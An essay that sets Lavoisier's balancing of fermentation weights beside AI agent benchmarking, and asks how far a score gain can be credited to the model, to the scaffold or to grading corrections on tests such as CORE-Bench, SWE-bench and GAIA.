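Calcination joins a metal to one part of the air, so Lavoisier could account for it with a few weights. Fermentation is harder to follow because sugar disappears from the liquid, alcohol and a gas appear, and the water and yeast change too. In his *Traité élémentaire de chimie* (1789), Lavoisier tallied these changes, first by substance and then by element. The totals before and after agree exactly, which is a reason to ask how he obtained the figures.

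### The account for a hundred pounds of sugar

Lavoisier fermented plain sugar because he doubted that anyone could rigorously analyse fruit juice. He dissolved it in four times its weight of water, added yeast paste, and used an apparatus to collect the gas and weigh each product separately. The gas was fixed air, which he had renamed carbonic acid. The table gives his figures in French pounds of about 490 grams, with the smaller units converted to decimals.

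| Substance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 407.24 | 408.98 |
| Sugar | 100.00 | 4.09 |
| Dry yeast | 2.76 | 1.38 |
| Alcohol | 0 | 57.70 |
| Carbonic acid | 0 | 35.35 |
| Acetic acid | 0 | 2.50 |
| Total | 510.00 | 510.00 |

He then broke each substance down into its elements. He took sugar, for example, to be 64% oxygen, 28% carbon and 8% hydrogen. Adding up each element gives a second table, in which small differences are due to rounding.

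| Element | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 411.80 | 409.63 | −2.17 |
| Hydrogen | 69.38 | 71.55 | +2.18 |
| Carbon | 28.79 | 28.80 | +0.01 |
| Nitrogen | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 510.00 | 510.00 | 0 |

The totals match only because errors in the individual elements offset each other. Hydrogen is about 3% too high, and oxygen is too low.

Lavoisier had once held that water decomposes during fermentation. He withdrew the claim in the *Traité*, arguing that the sugar consumed contained enough of every element to make all the alcohol, carbonic acid and acetic acid. His weights don't support this argument, because by his own figures that sugar contained 7.7 pounds of hydrogen, while the alcohol and acetic acid contained 9.7. He was nearly right about the chemistry, though, since cane sugar takes up only a little water as it ferments.

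### Measured and calculated figures

Lavoisier fermented a few pounds of sugar at a time and scaled the results up to a hundred, so the 510 pounds of liquid is a calculated figure. He warned that such experiments were far less exact than the grains in his printed figures suggested, and said he had kept the fractions only because the arithmetic produced them.

Before analysing the liquid, Lavoisier gives three weights: 35.35 pounds of dry gas, about 13.91 pounds of water that the gas carried off, and 460.74 pounds of remaining liquid. In his original units these add up to 510 pounds to the grain, or one part in 4.7 million. According to Bensaude-Vincent, in *La balança i l'ideal de mesura en l'obra de Lavoisier*, one of his large balances could detect about 20 milligrams in a load of 10 kilograms, or one part in 500,000. Collecting a gas is much less exact, so he probably found at least one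 of the three weights by subtracting the other two from 510.

The water is the most likely candidate. At the temperatures he mentions, roughly 19 to 23 °C, 35 pounds of carbonic acid can carry off less than half a pound of water vapour. By modern chemistry, this much sugar could also yield about 49 pounds of carbonic acid, 14 more than he recorded. So most of the "water" was probably gas he failed to collect. He had made the same kind of mistake in 1775, when he counted lost mercury as gas. A figure found by subtraction includes whatever the experimenter missed, so the total balances no matter how much that was.

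The carbon figures are suspicious too. The totals before and after fermentation agree to the grain, apart from a difference of one gros (an eighth of an ounce), even though Lavoisier's compositions were badly wrong. He put cane sugar at 28% carbon, when it is about 42%, and his figures imply 29% for alcohol, which is about 52%. Independent errors of that size would be unlikely to cancel so neatly. He may have calculated one composition from the other by assuming that the carbon balanced.

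Lavoisier openly describes his general method, comparing the materials and products to an algebraic equation in which the chemist can treat each quantity in turn as the unknown and use calculation and experiment to correct each other. He says he had often corrected his first results this way, but doesn't identify which ones. Bensaude-Vincent, citing a study of the laboratory notes, reports that he sometimes adjusted results to make inputs and outputs balance, and that in print he admitted this only for his work on water. The fermentation chapter is at least a partial exception.

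### Conservation as a starting assumption

Correcting a measurement to make an account balance makes sense only if one already believes that it must balance, as Lavoisier did. When he introduces fermentation, he states that nothing is created, that the amount of matter is the same before and after an operation, and that the kind and quantity of the elements do not change. He says the whole art of chemical experiment rests on this principle, because chemists must assume that the elements of a body equal those they extract from it.

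Morizot, Depretto and colleagues (2026), in *Activité historique, expérimentale et philosophique pour l'enseignement du principe de conservation*, a guide for French teachers, note that Lavoisier introduces the conservation principle with the word "for". He needs it as a premise for the fermentation problem and does not derive it from the weights. The guide adds that chemists who apply the principle look for a missed product if the products weigh significantly less than the ingredients, and for an overlooked ingredient if the products weigh more.

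Lavoisier required every element to balance separately. This rule is stronger than conservation of total weight, which, as Morizot and colleagues point out, would allow lead to turn into an equal weight of gold. By his rule, the extra hydrogen in his table should have led him to look for a missing ingredient. But the excess came from his faulty figures for the substances' compositions, so the rule is useful only when a discrepancy is larger than the errors of measurement.

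Chemists who follow this rule will never let a single mismatch in weight refute conservation. The principle need not be empty, though, because the search for missing matter can succeed or fail. The historian Whewell gives an example from the burning of gases, where chemists had overlooked the small amounts of water that many such processes produce. Once they noticed the water, it explained the whole change. If such searches had kept failing, chemists would have had good reason to abandon the principle.

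### Historians on the balance

In *Measuring and Calculation in Chemistry* (1978), Szabadváry argues that neither Lavoisier nor Lomonosov proved conservation of mass with a balance, and that both simply stated it, as Francis Bacon had in 1620 and Greek philosophers had some two thousand years earlier. He rejects the popular account that Lavoisier discovered the principle by weighing. Distillations' *Revolutionary Instruments* (2008), a magazine article about Lavoisier's apparatus, gives that account, crediting him with showing that the total mass in a reaction must stay the same.

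Bensaude-Vincent also denies that the balance overthrew phlogiston. Chemists had long owned balances and known that metals gain weight when heated in air. In the 1750s Joseph Black weighed magnesia alba (magnesium carbonate) before and after heating it, and inferred from the loss that a gas, which he called fixed air, had escaped.

The historian Holmes objects that scholars have confused Lavoisier's leading part in the chemical revolution with his reputation as the founder of modern chemistry, which he thinks has obscured what the revolution was about. The distinction is useful here because a method can be important to later chemistry without having decided the dispute over phlogiston. In *Antoine Lavoisier*, Holmes also suggests that Lavoisier came to understand the power of his quantitative method only gradually, during 1773. If so, he deposited his sealed note on calcination before he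 fully grasped the method that supposedly produced the revolution.

Still, the balance let chemists ask how much of a substance had left or joined a body. Bensaude-Vincent stresses that Lavoisier regularly weighed the whole and then the parts, as he had with the pelican, and that he combined the balance with instruments for measuring gases, which had been the hardest to account for. To find a gas's density, as Distillations describes, he pumped most of the air out of a glass balloon of about 17 litres, weighed it, let in the gas and weighed it again. He corrected for temperature, pressure and the air left behind by the pump. He could then convert any volume of that gas into a weight and include it with the weights of the solids and liquids.

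### Cavendish's alternative

The English chemist Henry Cavendish could answer that question without giving up phlogiston. In 1781 he began exploding inflammable air (hydrogen) with common air in a closed glass globe. John Warltire had reported that such explosions lost weight, which he thought the heat carried away. Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Air and Water*, report that Cavendish found a loss of a fifth of a grain at most, and usually none. The inflammable air and about a fifth of the common air had turned into a dew of pure water, which weighed as much as the gases that had disappeared.

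In 1784 Cavendish explained this by supposing that dephlogisticated air (oxygen) is water without its phlogiston. Inflammable air was either phlogiston itself or, as he thought likelier, water combined with phlogiston. It follows that adding oxygen to a body comes to the same thing as removing phlogiston and adding water:

oxygen = water − phlogiston

metal + oxygen = (metal − phlogiston) + water

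In the sealed retort, the tin gained 10 grains while the air lost 10. Suppose the tin gave up 1 grain of phlogiston (an illustrative figure), which combined with 10 grains of oxygen to make 11 grains of water, and this water then joined the remaining tin.

| Change in grains | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|
| Tin gives up | Nothing | 1 of phlogiston |
| Tin takes up | 10 of oxygen | 11 of water |
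| Net change in the tin | +10 | +10 |
| Net change in the air | −10 | −10 |
| Net change in the sealed retort | 0 | 0 |

If the tin gave up 2 grains of phlogiston and took up 12 of water, the last three rows would be the same. A more precise balance could not distinguish the two theories, because Cavendish's version predicts the same weights as Lavoisier's at every stage. Weighing had ruled out only a simpler theory, in which a metal loses phlogiston that has weight and takes in nothing.

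Looking for water in a calx does not settle the matter. The red calx of mercury gives off oxygen but no water when heated, which seems to favour Lavoisier. But Cavendish could also explain this by saying that the water in the calx returns its phlogiston to the mercury and leaves as dephlogisticated air.

Cavendish thought it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which account was true. He kept to phlogiston partly because he thought a plant was probably more compounded than the substances left after burning it, while Lavoisier's theory implied the reverse. He admitted that many people might not find this persuasive. Jungnickel and McCormmach judge that nobody could have refuted his version at the time, and say that French chemists did not try.

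The better argument against Cavendish is that he needed two transfers where Lavoisier needed one, and that nobody could say how much phlogiston was involved. In 1785 Lavoisier complained that phlogiston changed its properties to suit each explanation, sometimes having weight and sometimes not. This was fair to phlogiston chemists as a group, but less fair to Cavendish, who had set out one consistent scheme. It is also an argument about what makes a good theory, which weighing cannot settle.

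Chemists still came over to Lavoisier's side quickly. Richard Kirwan, a chemist who defended phlogiston, wrote in April 1787 that Cavendish had renounced it, and Jungnickel and McCormmach think this is probably true. Joseph Priestley never renounced it, but in *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston, and the Decomposition of Water* (1796) he acknowledged that science had seen few revolutions "so great, so sudden, and so general".

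### A substance without weight

Lavoisier's own chemistry included a substance that no balance could detect, the matter of heat, which he called caloric. He held that a gas forms when a substance combines with caloric. Fermentation gives off heat, but his fermentation table has no line for caloric. As Bensaude-Vincent points out, Lavoisier could not dismiss phlogiston for lacking weight without also dismissing caloric and light, both of which he listed among the simple substances.

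Cavendish's closed globe shows the difficulty, because its weight hardly changed when heat left it. This result fits both the theory that caloric is a weightless fluid and Cavendish's own view, which turned out to be correct, that heat is not a substance. Lavoisier did measure heat another way, using a calorimeter he designed with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It surrounds a reaction with ice and measures how much melts, which gives the amount of heat but does not show what heat is.

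### Argon and the conditions for weight accounting

In 1785 Cavendish asked whether phlogisticated air, now called nitrogen, might be a mixture. He passed electric sparks through common air with added oxygen until the volume stopped shrinking, then absorbed the remaining oxygen. A bubble of no more than 1/120 of the whole was left. Jungnickel and McCormmach suppose he attributed it to error or impurity.

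About a century later the physicist Lord Rayleigh compared nitrogen from the air with nitrogen from chemical compounds, and found the atmospheric nitrogen denser by about 1 part in 200. He could not tell from this difference alone whether the atmospheric nitrogen contained something heavier or the chemical nitrogen something lighter. William Ramsay remembered reading about Cavendish's bubble, and he and Rayleigh repeated the experiment on a larger scale and isolated an unknown gas, argon. In his history of the gases, Ramsay dates the discovery to 1894 and the full report to January 1895.

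Modern figures account for the discrepancy. Argon makes up about 1.2% of the gas that Rayleigh took for atmospheric nitrogen, and it is about 43% denser than nitrogen. Multiplying the two gives an excess density of about 0.5%, or 1 part in 200.

A gap in the weights can lead to a missing substance in this way only under certain conditions:

1. **The quantity is conserved.** If nitrogen could lose half a percent of its weight during preparation, the gap would be no evidence of another gas.
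2. **The quantity is additive.** A mixture weighs as much as its parts together, so a given share of a heavier gas raises the density by a predictable amount.
3. **The errors are far smaller than the gap.** An error of 3%, like the one in Lavoisier's hydrogen, would have hidden argon completely.
4. **Nothing crosses the boundary unweighed.** A leak can create a gap or conceal one.
5. **The experimenter measures the entries independently.** If one of them comes from subtraction, the total cannot reveal what is missing.
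6. **The rival explanations predict different weights.** Cavendish's and Lavoisier's did not. Rayleigh's two explanations both fitted the first comparison, so he and Ramsay had to isolate the gas.

Evaluators of AI systems can meet some of these conditions, for example by running more trials to reduce random error, but test scores do not meet the first two. If an agent solves ten more tasks than before, evaluators can search for the cause, but they cannot infer its size from the size of the gain. The cause might be one added sentence in the prompt or a hundred times as much computing.

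## CORE-Bench: one model's score under two scaffolds

In about a week at the end of 2025, the score of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 on a test called CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% and then to 95%, though the model itself did not change. The first rise followed a change of scaffold. The second came from correcting mistakes in the grading, which is like repairing a faulty balance.

### The test and the leaderboard

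In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce results from published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The hardest version, described in *CORE-Bench Hard* on the official leaderboard, gives the agent only a paper's accompanying files. The agent must install the software libraries the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the output and figures. Every single-run score on the leaderboard is a multiple of 1/45, so the test evidently has 45 tasks. The benchmark excludes papers whose code takes 45 minutes or more to run, and it tests only some of each paper's results. A high score therefore doesn't mean an agent could reproduce any paper in full.

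The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University, runs CORE-Bench and eight other tests of agents. The nine tests cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000. The researchers wanted to compare models under the same conditions, which earlier work had rarely done. Only two of the nine tests had previously been run with four or more of the models on their list in the same scaffold.

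HAL's solution was to run every model in the same one or two scaffolds for each test. For CORE-Bench it used CORE-Agent, whose prompts are specific to reproducing papers, and a generalist scaffold that uses the same tools and prompts across several tests. CORE-Agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, so it was a reasonable standard.

### A different scaffold: 42% to 78%

HAL first published a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the maintainers that the model did far better in a scaffold using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They spent three days checking his results, and on 3 December Kapoor (2025) confirmed the higher score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model solved 19 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, which cost about half as much.

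Carlini also ran three older Claude models in Claude Code. The table converts the published percentages into tasks solved out of 45, before any grading corrections. The leaderboard lists the two Sonnet runs in CORE-Agent as having a high reasoning budget.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 | +6 |
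| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | −4 |

Each score comes from a single run. With 45 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about four or five tasks. Chance probably doesn't explain a rise of 16 tasks, but it could easily explain Opus 4.1's loss of four.

The maintainers don't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much, but Kapoor suggests two possible explanations in the announcement. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

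Other results count somewhat against both explanations. If the detailed instructions were the main problem, Opus 4.5 should have done better in HAL's generalist scaffold, which lacks them. It scored 33% there, even lower than in CORE-Agent, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. As for tuning, a model evidently need not do best in its own developer's scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, a later model, Opus 4.6, did worse in Claude Code than in any of eight other scaffolds listed in *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026). CORE-Agent and the generalist scaffold both use the smolagents software library, so another possibility is that Opus 4.5 works badly with that library.

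More than one model may have been used. According to SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, Claude Code uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for some actions. If that happened here, changing the scaffold also added a second model. The gain can still be counted as a scaffold effect if calls to other models are part of the scaffold, but "the same model" then means only the same main model.

### Repaired grading: 78% to 95%

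CORE-Bench's designers had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run. The standard formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. The range extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is generous when results vary. But when all three runs give exactly the same number, *s* is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only in a distant decimal place because another computer rounded it differently.

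The grader also rejected valid readings of some loosely worded questions. In other cases, Opus 4.5 used a correct method that the designers had not expected. Gorinova and colleagues similarly criticise coding tests derived from one reference solution, which can penalise other solutions that are equally good.

The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked eight tasks correct. They removed a ninth task because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. No agent could have solved it, because the task depended on something from outside the system boundary that had stopped coming in. The corrected score was 95.5%, or 42 out of 44. (Adding eight to the original 35 would give 43, so either one of the eight or the removed task must already have counted as correct.)

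The score rose by about 53 percentage points in total. About 36 points (two-thirds) followed the change of scaffold, and about 18 came from the corrections. This split describes the order of events, but the first and last scores are not comparable, because the 42% for CORE-Agent still comes from the faulty grading. The leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

If the nine tasks contain all the grading errors, CORE-Agent's corrected score would be between 41% and 61%. It would be 61% (27 out of 44) if CORE-Agent had failed all eight regraded tasks only because of the grader, and 41% (18 out of 44) if it gained nothing from regrading and lost credit for the removed task. The corrected gap between the scaffolds would then be between 34 and 55 points, so the grading errors can't account for the whole effect of the scaffold and may have made it look smaller than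 it is.

If a balance always reads a gram too low, the error disappears when the chemist subtracts the weight before calcination from the weight after. Grading errors may not cancel when one scaffold's score is subtracted from another's. An agent that can't get the code to run fails under any grader, so a grader that is too strict about decimals lowers the scores only of agents that reach a right answer. When the designers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20% and the errors hardly showed. Kapoor concludes in the announcement that automatic grading was adequate up to about 80%, and that the remaining tasks needed checking by hand.

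Failures can also come from the test environment. Kapoor and colleagues examined logs from CORE-Bench and two other tests, and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a missing file, a crashing browser or an unavailable code library. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles caused a smaller share of the failures.

### The same model on SWE-bench Pro

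A second pair of scores for Opus 4.5 comes from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. An agent has to fix a bug or add a feature. Its changes must pass tests that the original code failed, and they must not break anything that worked. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 45.9%, plus or minus 3.6 points, for Opus 4.5 on the 731 public tasks using SWE-Agent, Scale's standard scaffold at the time. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a score of 55.4% in Claude Code and attribute the 9.5-point difference to the scaffold.

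The higher figure is less reliable than the lower one. Quesma's (2026) chart of SWE-bench Pro scores lists it as self-reported. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the same 731 tasks and got 49.75%. That reduces the gap to 3.9 points, which could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. Joobandi's company sells a rival scaffold, Auggie, which came first in his test with 51.8%, so he had a reason to prefer a low score for Claude Code. But his figure for Cursor, another rival, was only half a point higher than Claude Code's.

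The two scores for Claude Code are nearly six points apart, a larger gap than the one between Joobandi's score and the SWE-Agent score. Different versions or settings of Claude Code could explain this, as could chance. In any case, a scaffold's name isn't enough to identify what someone tested.

### HAL's widest gaps

HAL found its largest differences between scaffolds on a set of 50 bug reports from Python projects. According to the leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, OpenAI's small model o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, solved 54% of them in SWE-Agent and 6% in HAL's generalist scaffold. Another OpenAI model, o3, solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 0% in the generalist scaffold.

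If a model fixes nearly half of the bugs under one scaffold and none under another, the zero suggests a mechanical fault, such as an answer in a form the grader could not use, rather than a lack of programming knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found such a fault in a web-browsing test. The test's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

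Gaps like these affect anyone who uses that scaffold with that model. But they are poor estimates of how much a good scaffold improves on a working one, because fixing a single incompatibility might remove most of the gap.

### The case for the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim that scaffolds matter more than models. They argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often changes a score at least as much as the choice of model does.

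They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but will almost certainly still make some on a long task, so it has to be able to recover from them. The model receives only what the scaffold puts into its prompt, so it can correct a failed command only if the scaffold reports the failure.

To test the claim, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, twice each. The plainest scaffold could not retry or shorten a long history. The fullest could do both, and could also check the model's work and return to an earlier state. Moving a model from the plainest to the fullest raised its score by 8.5 to 13 points. Within each scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and a different model came first in each.

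Scores on public leaderboards also vary widely between scaffolds. In the Terminal-Bench results that Gorinova and colleagues list, Opus 4.6 ranges from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode scaffold. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models that had Terminal-Bench scores in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points.

This is good evidence that scaffolds can matter a great deal, but whether they matter more than the model depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so the small differences between the models are unsurprising. They also included a deliberately bare scaffold. Adding a weaker model would have made the choice of model look more important, and leaving out the bare scaffold would have made the choice of scaffold look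 less important.

The same problem affects their reading of HAL's results. They say the gaps between scaffolds on the 50 bug reports are much larger than the differences between models in either scaffold. This is roughly true of the three models they name. But on the full leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% in SWE-Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% with a high reasoning budget. This 48-point difference between models is as large as the difference between o4-mini's scores in the two scaffolds.

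Scores can differ much less between well-developed scaffolds. Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, reports a test in which a team at the research institute imec ran two models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using Claude Code, Codex and Pi as scaffolds. One model solved between 28 and 33 tasks, depending on the scaffold, and the other solved 32 or 33 with each.

### The reply: newer models in the same scaffold

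New models have added a lot even when the scaffold stays the same, whereas we would expect them to add little if scaffolds were responsible for most of the progress. Many of the figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that includes HAL's 50. Several evaluators run it in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line. Guo and colleagues collected the earlier scores below, and the last two rows come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

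| Test and scaffold | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | 24.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, Terminus 2 | GPT-5, 35.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 64.7% | 29.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.4% | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% | 20.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5, 69.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 96.2% | 27.2 |

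In the last two rows, the newer models used about as many tokens per task as the older ones, so longer attempts don't explain the gains. Strong models needed very little scaffold on these tasks. Two models on the same leaderboard also ran in their developers' own scaffolds, and both did slightly worse there. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex.

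These comparisons hold the scaffold nearly fixed. Vals AI runs each model with its developer's default settings, which can differ between models. A scaffold can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI, for example, warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for the test in February 2026, so comparing scores from before and after that date means comparing different scaffolds as well as different models.

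Training models to do work that scaffolds used to do also makes it hard to say what belongs to the model. Guo and colleagues describe training that increasingly covers planning, using tools, checking results and recovering from errors. A model trained this way can do well in a bare scaffold partly because it no longer needs a separate program to prompt it to run the tests. The gain comes from the new model, but an older model in a better scaffold might have achieved some of it.

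The reply therefore refutes the idea that scaffolds account for nearly all recent progress, but not the narrower claim of Zhang and colleagues. Their claim is about models of similar ability, and the models paired in the table differ greatly in ability.

### Why the scaffold has no fixed share

The choice between CORE-Agent and Claude Code made a large difference to Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. Of the 35 tasks the model solved, it solved 16 only after the scaffold changed. This doesn't mean that the scaffold supplies 46% of the model's ability, because the same change produced no comparable gain for Opus 4.1.

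Suppose a team starts with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, which solved 23 tasks before the grading corrections, and ends with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which solved 35. If the team changes the scaffold first, its score falls by four tasks, then rises by 16 when it changes the model, so it will probably credit the model. If it changes the model first, the score also falls by four, but the rise of 16 comes with the new scaffold. The scaffold then seems to deserve the credit, although the team ends with the same system and the same score.

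## Models crossed with scaffolds on GAIA: dividing a score between the two

On CORE-Bench, credit for a gain went to the model or to the scaffold depending on which the team changed first. That comparison rested on four single runs. A crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks, shows how each model performs in each scaffold, and repeated attempts show how much of the difference could be chance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind.

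### Five models in three scaffolds

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant. To answer one, an agent may have to search the web, read a file and combine several facts. A program then checks its short answer. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

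ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, is a single loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. In planner-actor-rater, the same model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools and judges the answer. If it rejects the answer, it revises the plan and tries again. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools and then works through it from a fresh prompt.

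Each of five models had three attempts at every question in every scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255. The questions and the grader were the same throughout, and reasoning mode was off for every model. Starace had also planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct kept its standard web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. Some attempts by the Claude models crashed because Anthropic's web tool returned an error code that the test software could not handle. The main figures leave those attempts out, and the figures in brackets count them as wrong.

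| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 (42.6) | 24.5 (22.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 (62.0) | 71.0 (59.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 (69.8) | 82.4 (65.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest effect is Opus's gain of 28 points (95% interval 21 to 36) from switching from ReAct to planner-actor-rater. If crashed attempts are counted as wrong, the gain is only 14 points (95% interval 7 to 22).

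The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The fault affected 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in planner-actor-rater and none in ReAct, so counting crashes as failures unfairly lowers planner-actor-rater's score. But excluding them assumes those attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. The fault occurred in runs long enough for the software to have cut early steps from the history, and long runs probably go with harder questions.

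Tools are part of the scaffold, so this is a scaffold effect, but it may come more from the web search than from the planner or the rater. The fairest test of how the loop is organised compares the two scaffolds that had the same tools. Moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor made almost no difference to Opus's score, lowered Haiku's by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11. The intervals for Haiku and Gemini both exclude zero. Haiku's score still falls by 20 points if crashes count as failures, and Gemini had no crashes.

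Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, the prediction held at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. These figures exclude crashes. When crashes are counted as wrong answers, Sonnet has the smallest gap at both levels.

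For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scaffolds' scores was 6 points, with an interval from 2 to 13. Starace treats this as borderline evidence of a scaffold effect because the interval excludes zero. But this gap can never be negative, so its interval will nearly always exclude zero, even if the scaffolds are equally good. When GPT-5.5's scaffolds are compared in pairs, all three intervals include zero.

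### Whether the ranking changed

With crashed attempts left out, GPT-5.5 comes first in ReAct, Opus in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Sonnet and Haiku come fourth and fifth in all three scaffolds.

The changes at the top are less certain than they look. If crashes count as failures, Opus is third in all three scaffolds, and the only change is that Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 in planner-then-executor. The intervals for the leading models also overlap. But the experiment does show that the gaps between models depend on the scaffold. Opus trailed GPT-5.5 by 21 points in ReAct. In planner-then-executor it was marginally ahead, or 17 points behind if crashes count as failures. Starace tested whether scaffold effects differ between models and found a probability below 0.0001 that chance would produce differences this large, however the crashes were treated.

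GAIA results on HAL, the public leaderboard that also runs CORE-Bench, change more with the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues compared how models ranked in HAL's generalist scaffold and in one built for web research. Two models picked at random had about a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Many of those models have similar scores, so some of the reordering is probably noise.

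### One gain, counted in two orders

Invented scores make the arithmetic of attribution easier to follow than real ones. Suppose a team replaces both its model and its scaffold, and has tested all four combinations:

| Invented scores | Simple scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

The total gain is 50 points. If the team counts the model first, the score goes from 20 to 40 to 70, so the model gets 20 points and the scaffold 30. If it counts the scaffold first, the score goes from 20 to 30 to 70, so the scaffold gets 10 points and the model 40. Changing the order doubles the model's contribution, although the systems and their scores are the same.

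The two counts differ by the interaction:

70 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 20

Changing only the model adds 20 points, changing only the scaffold adds 10, and changing both adds 50. The team credits the extra 20 points to whichever part it counts second.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids the choice of order by averaging over all possible orders. Here it gives the model (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and the scaffold (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. Giving each part its separate gain plus half of the interaction produces the same split, 20 + 10 for the model and 10 + 10 for the scaffold. Climate scientists use the Shapley value to divide a change in temperature among its causes, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) includes a proof that the two methods give the same result for any number of causes.

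### The choice of scale

Gundlach and colleagues point out that going from 94% to 95% is often a bigger improvement in ability than gaining one point in the middle of the range. They therefore convert percentage scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

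In log-odds, the four invented scores of 20%, 40%, 30% and 70% are −1.39, −0.41, −0.85 and +0.85. The total gain is 2.23. The new model alone adds 0.98 and the rich scaffold alone adds 0.54, which leaves 0.71 for the interaction. That is about 32% of the gain, compared with 40% when the gain is measured in percentage points.

In other cases the interaction disappears. Suppose the old system scores 50%, either change alone raises this to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%. The separate gains add up to 60 percentage points but the joint gain is only 44, so each improvement seems to reduce the benefit of the other. The odds of success, however, are 1 to 1 for the old system, 4 to 1 with either change, and 16 to 1 with both. Each change quadruples the odds whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

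Weights have neither problem. Their total is the same in any order, and switching from grains to grams multiplies every weight by the same number, so the air's share of a calx doesn't change. But converting percentages to log-odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others, and testers have no way to check whether abilities add up, as a chemist can with weights by putting two bodies in the same pan.

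Some interactions remain on any scale that preserves the order of scores. In Starace's experiment, replacing planner-actor-rater with planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score and lowered Haiku's. On any such scale, one change is still a rise and the other a fall, so they cannot be equal. This kind of interaction is much better evidence that a scaffold suits some models and not others than one in which both models gain by different amounts.

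### What a Shapley share means

A Shapley share is a convention for dividing credit. It is a sensible one, because the shares add up to the whole gain and no part gets more credit for being counted later. But the four scores don't show that the model and the scaffold each deserve half of the interaction. People split it equally because they have no reason to favor one part over the other.

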